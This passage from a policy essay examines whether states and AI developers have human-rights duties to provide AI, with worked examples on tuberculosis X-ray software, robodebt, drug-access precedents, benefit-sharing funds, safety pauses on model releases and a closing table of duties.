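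Toyama's claim that technology cannot replace missing ability therefore seems too strong for a narrow task where the tool supplies the skill. He wrote mainly about computers, phones and television, which give people information and leave them to act on it. His argument still applies to everything around the task. The software will not order drugs or repair the X-ray machine, and a ministry that for years ignored month-long delays in its reports may also ignore the software's results. Toyama's advice to build on efforts that already work would mean starting in districts with a functioning tuberculosis programme. That is efficient, but it would reach the worst-served districts last, so the ministry would also need to strengthen their clinics.

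### Machines for the poor

Governments can also use technology mainly to spend less on poor people. In a 2019 report to the UN General Assembly on the digital welfare state, Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, warned of stumbling "zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia". He described governments that used digital systems to identify claimants, decide who qualified, calculate payments and look for fraud. These reforms often came with budget cuts, stricter conditions and fewer services.

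Australia's "robodebt" scheme illustrates the danger. From 2015 the government compared benefit payments with tax records, and assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lose the job and claim benefits for the next six. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat an honest claimant as having hidden earnings. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, but the new system left claimants to disprove the alleged debts. The government pursued more than 400,000 people on this basis before conceding that the debts were unlawful.

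Robodebt used simple arithmetic and was meant to recover money, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can read an X-ray. Alston wanted governments to start by asking how technology could raise the living standards of the worst off, instead of concentrating on fraud and savings. He did not oppose technology as such, and his position is compatible with a duty to provide AI where it gives people something they lack.

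He also criticised services that are digital "by default" and in practice cannot be used any other way. Even in the United Kingdom, he noted, about a fifth of people lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life. *Human Rights and Digital Health Technologies* (Sun, Esom and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues, from the ban on discrimination, that people who cannot or do not want to use a digital service must have an effective alternative that achieves the same purpose. This matters most for tools that patients operate themselves, such as a chatbot that books appointments, and less for software that reads X-rays, which requires no digital skills from the patient.

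Many people fear that the poor will get machines while the rich get people. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described a similar division in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), for example among employers who use personal recommendations for senior jobs and automated tests for low-paid ones. In medicine, the division is often slightly different, because the rich may get the same machine as the poor and also a person to check it. Women in the Swedish breast-screening trial got both AI and a radiologist, whereas a patient in a remote clinic may get only the software.

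The lack of a radiologist matters most when something goes wrong. A radiologist can look again at a puzzling image, notice a disease that nobody asked about, or explain the result to the clinic's nurse. Using AI in place of radiologists for poor people also has a political drawback. The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued in the 1960s that separate services for poor people tend to become poor services, because influential people do not use them and have little reason to defend them.

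A government can reduce this inequality without withholding the software. It can require the same proof of accuracy for remote clinics as for hospitals in the capital, publish the software's errors at both, and pay a few radiologists to review difficult images by phone or internet. It could also use the same software in the hospitals that ministers and their families attend, so that influential people would notice when it failed.

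### When is replacing staff a retrogressive measure?

Giving software to a clinic that has no radiologist takes nothing away from its patients, but replacing a radiologist with software may leave patients with a worse service, which would be a retrogressive measure.

Patients have no right to keep a particular member of staff, though dismissed workers have rights of their own. The comparison should be between the old service and the new one, including their quality and how easily patients can reach them. If the new service serves every group at least as well, the state has not reduced anyone's enjoyment of the right to health, even if it employs fewer people.

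A better average does not establish this. Suppose a region has 1,000 tuberculosis patients, 200 of whom also have HIV, and its radiologists find 90 per cent of cases in both groups. The software finds 94 per cent of cases in patients without HIV but only 80 per cent in those with it. It therefore finds 912 cases to the radiologists' 900, but 20 fewer among patients with HIV.

| | Patients | Found by radiologists | Found by software |
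|---|---|---|---|
| Without HIV | 800 | 720 | 752 |
| With HIV | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 912 |

The software finds 12 more cases overall but misses 20 more among patients with HIV, who are the most likely to die. The change is retrogressive for these patients and may also be discriminatory. The ministry could avoid the loss by keeping enough radiologists to read their X-rays.

It would also have to count everything the radiologists did. Software that detects tuberculosis does not look for broken ribs, and an interpreter may notice that a patient is too frightened to ask a question. If the ministry compares the software with the radiologists only on the task it bought the software for, it will overlook these losses.

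Where patients lose something, the state has to justify it. In *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said it would examine whether the state had a reasonable justification, studied the alternatives thoroughly and gave the people affected a genuine part in the decision. It also asks whether the measure does lasting harm to the right to social security, and whether an independent national body reviewed the measure. To justify an AI system, the ministry would need results from its own patients, broken down by group, and a record of other ways it could have saved the money.

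How the state spends the savings also matters, because the Committee considers whether a state has fully used its available resources when it judges a backward step. Suppose ten radiologists cost $600,000 a year, while software with two radiologists to check it costs $250,000. If the ministry spends the other $350,000 on nurses who treat tuberculosis, it can weigh a gain in health against any loss. If the finance ministry takes the money for something unrelated to these rights, patients get a worse service and nothing in return.

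UN bodies expect a retrogressive measure to be temporary. This condition would be especially hard to meet, because governments that replace staff with software usually mean the change to last. A government would therefore do better to prove that nobody loses than to argue that the loss is justified. It could run both systems side by side for a year and keep its staff until it has compared the results. This would cost more at first, but a ministry that has dismissed its radiologists cannot quickly rehire them if the software fails or its price rises.

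A government can reach the same result without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty as people retire. Patients would find this harder to challenge, because no single vacancy looks like a decision to reduce the service. The ministry should still have to make the comparison before it closes the posts or stops training new specialists.

### Waiting also has victims

A government that refuses a technical fix may not carry out the deeper reform either, though critics of such fixes sometimes write as if it will. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology is often the best feasible way to fulfill a right because institutional reform can take decades or fail when people cannot coordinate. Their evidence includes mobile phones in low-income countries, which helped people earn a living and get information without waiting for better institutions.

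The cost of waiting can be large. Suppose that late reports would leave 200 tuberculosis patients a year untreated in the district, that software would find 180 of them, and that a radiologist, who would find 190, will take ten years to train. If the ministry refuses the software in the meantime, 1,800 patients whom it could have found will go untreated. Even if buying the software meant that the radiologist never came, it would take 190 years for the other policy to catch up:

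180*t* = 190(*t* − 10), so *t* = 190

The calculation counts only tuberculosis. A radiologist would also find cancers and fractures, so permanently losing the radiologist could do far more harm than estimated. That is a strong reason to train the radiologist as well as use AI, but it does little to justify leaving ten years of X-rays unread.

Most people accept technical fixes when they work. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of eyeglasses. Societies could adapt to people with poor eyesight, but they generally prefer to correct their vision.

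The seat belt is a more complicated success. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that the three-point belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other manufacturers use freely, has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States. It did nothing about drunk drivers or dangerous roads. In the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore a belt, and use rose sharply after states began to require it, so the invention saved most of those lives with the help of the social engineering that Weinberg had hoped to avoid.

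A duty to use what works is different from a belief that technology is always best. The duty is to meet a claim that people already have, which requires comparing the new tool with every other way of meeting it. This duty favours X-ray software in a district without a radiologist, but it would have required Peru to stop buying laptops, and it favours lesson plans over chatbots wherever children learn more from them for the same money.

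Officials may still lean towards buying. If they must explain every refusal of a cheap tool but never a purchase, signing the contract is the safest course for them, and suppliers will encourage it. A ministry should therefore have to publish the same evidence whether it buys a tool or refuses it: what its patients or pupils lacked, which alternatives it compared, and how it will find out whether the tool helped.

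## Which duties fall on states, and which on AI developers?

A ministry that decides to use AI usually has to buy it from a private company, which has not signed the Covenant and may not have an office in the country. If the company charges too much, offers no Somali version or withdraws its product, has it wronged the patients, or has only their government failed them?

### What states must do about companies

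The Covenant binds states, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24* (2017), on business, deals with companies only "indirectly". To respect people's rights, a state must not put a company's interests ahead of them without good reason. To protect those rights, it must require companies to look for and prevent harm in their own operations and their suppliers' (human rights due diligence), and it must give victims a remedy. To fulfil them, it may have to provide a service itself, raise progressive taxes, or direct companies' efforts towards meeting the rights. The two duties that Prince and colleagues propose, to allow useful medical AI and to pay for it where affordable, also fall on the state.

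A government cannot escape its duties by hiring a contractor. If it instructs a software company to turn away patients who have no identity card, the government is as responsible as if its own clerks had turned them away.

The Committee accepts that private companies may run traditionally public services, but wants governments to impose "public service obligations" on them. For water and electricity, these can include serving everyone, keeping the supply running, following pricing rules and giving users a say. Private health providers must not deny people affordable and adequate care. The comment doesn't mention AI, but a state could similarly require a company whose software reads most of the country's X-rays to serve remote clinics. The company's legal duty would then come from national law or its contract.

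This works only if the developer wants the business. A small country that spends $200,000 a year on software has little bargaining power because the developer can leave, but ten such countries buying together have more.

Some national courts also impose duties on private parties directly. The Committee cites *Daniels v Scribante* (2017), in which a South African woman living on someone else's farm wanted to level her floors and install running water at her own expense. The Constitutional Court ruled for her and held that private owners can have positive duties under the constitution. But the owner mainly had to allow the improvements, which is much less demanding than supplying a service.

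### What companies must do

The main international human rights standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights, and should try to prevent such harm by firms they deal with when it is directly linked to their own products. This responsibility applies to companies of every size, whatever national law requires. The principles are not a treaty and no court enforces them, although some countries have put parts of them into law.

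A responsibility to respect a right does not by itself oblige a company to supply anything. A developer that has never sold X-ray software in a poor country has left the patients there no worse off. Withdrawing a product is different, because the UN human rights office defines an adverse impact as an action that "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy their rights. If clinics have relied on the software for three years and no longer have a radiologist, switching it off overnight could meet that definition. The developer may therefore have to give notice and help with the handover, even though it had no duty to enter the country.

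The UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, applied the principles to AI in the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), concentrating on governments and companies that buy AI from others. Officials often know much less than the seller and have little time to question its claims. Few companies build AI, so a buyer can become locked in to one supplier. In Chile, standard tender documents ask suppliers for fairness statistics, an analysis of bias and extra data protection. The Working Group wants businesses and public authorities to bear the burden of proof when someone complains of harm, because a patient, for example, can hardly prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect.

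It can easily become unclear whether the buyer or the seller is responsible. When Spain's data regulator fined the national football league over biometric checks in stadiums, the league replied that it was not the one processing the data. The Working Group also mentions a 2016 partnership between London's Royal Free hospital trust and DeepMind, now part of Google. The trust had given DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records for a kidney-injury app. In 2017 the British data regulator found that the trust had broken the law, but made no such finding against DeepMind. A ministry's contract should therefore state who is responsible for which mistakes.

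### The precedent in medicines

Paul Hunt, the UN's first Special Rapporteur on the right to health, tried to make drug companies responsible for widening access to medicines as well as for avoiding harm. Under his *Human Rights Guidelines for Pharmaceutical Companies in relation to Access to Medicines* (2008), each company should adopt an access policy and let an independent body monitor it. The company should consider every way of making its medicines affordable to as many people as possible, including lower prices in poorer countries and licences for other manufacturers. It should contribute to research on neglected diseases and respect governments' right to issue compulsory licences. It should not lobby for stricter patent rules than world trade law requires.

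In a 2009 report on the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Hunt argued that society grants a company a temporary monopoly on a life-saving medicine, so the company should take all reasonable steps to make that medicine widely accessible, within a viable business model.

GSK replied that it did not accept that the right to health imposed such duties on it. The industry also argued that governments are responsible for health, that nobody had defined how much access would be enough, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. It blamed weak clinics and poor distribution more than patents. This was partly true, since South Africa was slow to distribute nevirapine even when it could get the drug for free. But at $10,000 per patient, most countries could not have treated HIV on a large scale even with good clinics.

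Hunt's guidelines never became law. When the Committee wrote about business nine years later, it cited his report only for a point about lax approval of new medicines.

Drug companies' practices changed more than the law did. In 2009 GSK capped its prices in the poorest countries at 25 per cent of what it charged in rich ones. Since 2010 the UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool has negotiated licences that let generic manufacturers supply poorer countries. Companies choose whether to take part and which countries a licence covers, so patients in excluded countries have no claim against the company.

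### Is an AI model like a patented drug?

Medicines and AI models are both very expensive to develop, but each further copy or use costs comparatively little. Hunt's argument about monopolies fits AI less well, because a clinic can often choose among several models that do the same job, whereas a patient with a rare cancer may need one particular drug. The argument is more persuasive for a specialised AI product with few approved competitors, such as software that detects tuberculosis.

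In some ways, though, a developer has more control than a drug company. A patent makes the invention public and usually expires after 20 years, but a developer can keep its model's parameters secret indefinitely. A developer can also change or shut down a model on its own servers at any time, whereas a pill still works after it is sold, whatever happens to the manufacturer. For AI, continuity of service may therefore matter as much as price.

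AI developers may also have a reason to restrict access that rarely applies to drug companies. A medicine mostly endangers the person who takes it, but someone can use a powerful general-purpose model to attack other people, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers.

### Does the technology belong to the world?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a much broader case than Hunt. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that could transform many areas of life and do enormous good. The benefit can be a service or a share of the money, but people must be able to use it. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, although their July 2026 paper says that it does not necessarily reflect the company's views.

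Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may earn more than others, but reject an exclusive claim to the benefits, like that of the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations, hiding them under the drapes during births. Doctors adopted forceps widely only after a Flemish surgeon, who had independently invented a similar tool, demonstrated it in public in 1723.

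The paper's first argument, from human rights, covers technologies that are necessary to fulfil a right or are the best feasible means of doing so. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is mostly not yet necessary, and that this kind of claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

There are two views of who must provide what AI makes feasible. On the institutional view, the duty belongs first to a person's own state. If that state fails or is unable to act, the duty can pass to whoever has the capacity, such as a richer country or the company that controls the technology. On the interactional view, human rights give everyone, including companies, duties from the start. Duties to help are imperfect, so a company can choose how to do its fair share, but it may have to do more than its share if others do nothing.

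The second argument is from beneficence, the duty to do good. It holds that anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. This principle is less demanding than Singer's and covers benefits well beyond basic needs.

The third argument starts from the luck of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where they are born, so those who were lucky should help make people's chances fairer, and technology is a powerful way to do it. Critics can agree that the difference is unfair but deny that people who did not cause it have a duty to correct it.

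The fourth argument is about where inventions come from. AI developers rely on centuries of science, and on the present work of teachers, miners and the people who write the text that models learn from. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people do not normally owe anything for benefits they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers do not receive this knowledge passively, because they gather it on an industrial scale to make money. It is harder to show that the inhabitants of a remote island contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can measure each person's share, so the practical course is to let everyone benefit. That seems a fair rule of thumb, but it does not show that everyone has earned something.

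The last argument is about the rules of the world economy, which profoundly affect people who never agreed to them. Some of these rules keep poor countries poor. Everyone who takes part in the world economy shares a responsibility to fix this, and those with the most power may bear more of it.

The arguments from beneficence, luck and the world economy would apply to a rich bank as much as to an AI company. The argument from knowledge gives AI companies a special duty, while the argument from human rights does so only when they are best placed to help.

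Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, also argue from the public origins of AI's training data. They want the law to guarantee access to AI while protecting future generations from its energy use, and they note that the EU's AI Act gives nobody a right of access. They expect shortages of energy and network capacity to make companies ration AI by price and region. But they forecast 1.47 billion people each sending 60 requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion requests a second in total, which seems far too high.

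### Cost, property and incentives

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer the objection about cost by comparing a company's sacrifice with the good it would do. By that measure, a company might have to give away nearly everything it owns, as long as others gained more than it lost. Few people besides Singer would accept that conclusion. A more moderate rule would be based only on the cost of serving one more user.

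Suppose a developer spends $900 million on a model that will answer 10 billion requests, and each request costs 1 cent to run. To recover its costs, it must charge an average of

$900 million / 10 billion + 1 cent = 10 cents

If a fifth of the requests come from poor countries that pay only the 1 cent running cost, everyone else has to pay 12.25 cents. If people in those countries would never have paid 10 cents, the other customers would have had to pay 12.25 cents anyway, because the poor countries' requests would not have existed at the higher price. Selling at running cost to people who could not otherwise buy therefore costs almost nothing, as long as rich customers cannot get the same price.

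The example also shows the limits of such a duty. If the developer had to charge everyone 1 cent, it would never recover the $900 million, and investors would be unlikely to fund the next model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers need a fair return, but leave open whether subsidies, markets or new institutions should spread the benefits.

A libertarian would object that a company owns what it builds and may refuse to share it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is hard to explain why one party's invention should oblige everyone else to respect an exclusive claim. Human rights law also gives the company little support. Article 15 of the Covenant protects authors' interests in their work, but the Committee distinguishes this human right from most intellectual property rights.

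A company's lack of an exclusive claim does not by itself oblige it to provide a service. A state could instead tax the company's profits and use the money to buy what its people need. This would meet their claim without requiring a software company to run part of a health system, but it would not help a poor country if all the profits arose elsewhere.

### Who gave the company the right to decide?

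When a duty passes to whoever has the capacity to fulfil it, powerful companies can gain influence as well as responsibility. An imperfect duty lets a company choose whom to help and how. It might offer chatbots to schools in the capital when the health ministry's priority is X-ray software for remote districts. Voters can't vote out a foreign company for bad choices, as they can a minister.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set aside who should govern a technology, although they say people probably have a right to a voice in it. Their argument would be safer if it required that a country's public institutions decide whether and how to use the help a company offers. Where a government is too corrupt or repressive to decide fairly, the company could work through local clinics or charities, but it should still consult the people it means to help.

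Help from companies can also weaken a state's efforts. The Committee warned that badly regulated private schools can give states "a convenient excuse" for neglecting their duties. Donated AI tutors could give the same excuse to a government that does not want to pay teachers. On the institutional view, the company's duty is a substitute for the state's, so the state still has its duty and should have a date for taking over from the company.

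### What richer states owe

The duty of international assistance in article 2(1) has no set amount, and states disagree about whether it is legally binding. In 2005, during negotiations on the Optional Protocol, Britain, France, Canada and others called international assistance an important moral obligation but not a legal entitlement. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for aid of 0.7 per cent of national income. The main donor countries gave 0.33 per cent on average in 2024, and only four reached the target.

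In its comment on science, the Committee specified that richer states should share the benefits of science "with due incentives and regulations", counter the loss of scientists from developing countries, and help those countries build their scientific capacity. Developing states should seek help if they lack the money or technology to meet their obligations. A health minister who says that X-ray software is unaffordable should therefore be able to show that the ministry asked donors for it.

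*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) finds further support in the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. The paper compares this right with the principle in climate agreements that all countries have responsibilities, but these differ with their capabilities. Dividing duties by capability is sensible, but the legal basis is weaker. The 1986 declaration does not bind states and the right remains contested, although the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes it binding on its parties.

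Duties not to obstruct are firmer than duties to pay. The Committee holds that a state must not obstruct another state's efforts to meet its own obligations. A government may have good security reasons to restrict exports of advanced chips, but a ban that stopped a foreign hospital from running diagnostic software would be hard to justify if a narrower ban would serve the same security purpose.

The Committee also asks states to combat tax avoidance by multinational companies. Suppose a developer makes $10 million in profit in a poor country but reports it in a tax haven. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the country loses $2.5 million, enough for 2.5 million X-ray readings at $1 each.

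The Covenant requires states to regulate companies based in their territory, even when those companies act abroad. This leaves a large gap for AI, because several leading developers are American and the United States, unlike China, France and the United Kingdom, has not ratified the Covenant.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits

UN experts warned in July 2026 that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to narrow it. Richer countries and companies can share access to finished AI systems, the money that AI earns, or the resources people need to build AI, such as computing power and data.

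Access to a finished system could provide the X-ray ministry with readings within months, but the ministry would depend on the supplier. Computing power and training would let local researchers adapt a model to their own patients, but that takes years. Money is the most flexible form of help, since the ministry could spend it on drugs if it needed those more.

The best-known plan for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion a year, so the plan would raise no money at today's profits. But a company may agree more readily to give up money it does not expect to earn.

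In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI. In February 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, set a target of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That is less than $1.40 for each of the 2.2 billion people who are offline, too little to connect them to the internet, but it could pay for shared computing centres and for testing AI in local languages. Any contributions would be voluntary.

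Smaller programmes do have funding. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for AI in development, mainly in Africa. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies for AI in the public interest. This money can pay for useful work, but no ministry can claim support from either programme as a right.

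### What developers already offer

Developers already provide a good deal of AI free or at a discount. Many have free versions that anyone with an internet connection can use, subject to limits. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving users in India a free year of one of its paid plans. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary health clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The following month, Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government covering health, education and public services.

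Companies' voluntary programmes may help many people, and the companies deserve some credit for them. The programmes also bring companies new customers and goodwill. A duty would require things that a voluntary offer can leave out.

The first is continuity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. For most people this was an annoyance, but a clinic needs to know that it can still use the model it tested next month. If a ministry takes six months to test a replacement and the company gives two months' notice before withdrawing the old version, clinics would have no approved tool for four months. The contract should require notice at least as long as the test.

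A duty also requires a price that the ministry can plan for. Anthropic's work in Rwanda includes 2,000 licences for educators. At the usual price of $20 a month, these would cost $480,000 a year, a large sum for a poor country's schools to find when a donation ends. Before accepting such a gift, a government should know what the service will cost afterwards and decide whether it would still want it at that price.

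Local languages are a harder requirement, because adding a language is easier than making a system accurate in it. Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024, about a quarter of them African, which helps people who had no such tool before. But the errors in Somali medical translations show why a ministry needs test results for each language and task. The Working Group told the UN Human Rights Council that most AI systems are less accurate in languages other than English, and noted that some governments train their own models. Spain, for example, is building models in Spanish and its other official languages.

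Accountability is usually the weakest part of a voluntary programme. A company can end a free service or reduce its limits, and users have little basis for complaint because they paid nothing. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should give the people it affects a way to complain and obtain a remedy. For a national programme, that would mean published terms, an independent check on results and a local office or official required to answer complaints, so that patients don't have to write to a help desk in another country.

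A state can turn much of this into a legal duty by writing it into a contract. FIDH's *The UN Committee on ESCR underlines States’ obligations* reports that Zdzislaw Kedzia, then vice-chair of the Committee, saw a danger that states would "lose sight of what is obligatory" amid the many voluntary schemes for business. A health minister who announces a donation of AI licences still has to show what the state itself will provide.

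### When a developer withholds a model for safety

A duty to share AI can conflict with a duty to prevent harm, for example if a developer pauses the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it has better filters against misuse.

Most of the claims to AI discussed so far do not depend on new models. Specialised software reads chest X-rays, and existing language models can draft translations and explain fractions. A pause on new models would not take these away. It would conflict with a claim to AI only where a new model would do something important that older ones cannot, such as translating reliably into Somali.

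A developer's duty to prevent harm, where it is real, usually comes before its duty to supply a model. A company's responsibility to respect human rights includes not contributing to abuses. A developer would fail in that responsibility if it released a model knowing that criminals could easily use it against hospitals. Its duty to supply the model is weaker, and often only moral.

Whether a pause is justified still depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a new model would help 10,000 more patients a year than existing ones, so a six-month pause would leave 5,000 without that help. If releasing it without the pause carried a 1 per cent chance of an attack that seriously harmed a million people, the expected number of people harmed would be 10,000, and the pause would be justified. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the expected number would be 1,000, and the pause would do more harm than it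 prevented. Outsiders can rarely check which figure is closer to the truth.

A company that withholds a model should explain the danger as far as it safely can, say under what conditions it would release the model, and let independent experts examine its reasons. Otherwise it could present a commercial decision as a safety measure. A government that orders a delay could also misstate its reasons, but courts and parliaments can at least question it.

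The company can also look for a safer way to provide the benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest offering tools or services when sharing the technology itself would be dangerous. For example, a hospital could use a translation service built on the new model but not use the model for anything else. If the company lets selected partners use a model early, it should consider public hospitals in poor countries as well as its large customers.

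### Who owes what

The table shows who bears each duty. "Legal" means that the duty comes from the Covenant, unless the table lists another source. A moral duty can become legal when a country writes it into law.

| Duty | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use available resources effectively, including cheap AI where it is the best way to meet a right | The state where people need the service | Legal |
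| Protect people from harmful AI and give victims a remedy | The state where people use it | Legal |
| Regulate developers' conduct abroad | The state where the developer is based | Legal, in the Committee's view |
| Avoid obstructing another state's efforts to meet these rights | Every state | Legal, in the Committee's view |
| Help poorer states obtain and adapt AI | Richer states | Legal in the Committee's view, moral in that of some donors; no fixed amount |
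| Contribute to a UN fund for AI | States, companies and foundations | Voluntary |
| Avoid causing or contributing to harm, and check for it | Developers and companies that use AI | Moral, under the UN Guiding Principles; legal where national law requires it |
| Serve remote areas, limit prices and give notice of changes | Developers that run part of a public service | Legal, if a law or contract requires it |
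| Offer access at running cost to people who could not otherwise afford it | Developers with the capacity | Moral |
| Provide free versions and donated licences | Developers | Voluntary |
| Withhold a dangerous model until safeguards work, and explain why | Developers | Moral; legal where national law requires it |
| Use a validated tool with proper care | Clinicians whose institution has endorsed it | Legal, under negligence law |
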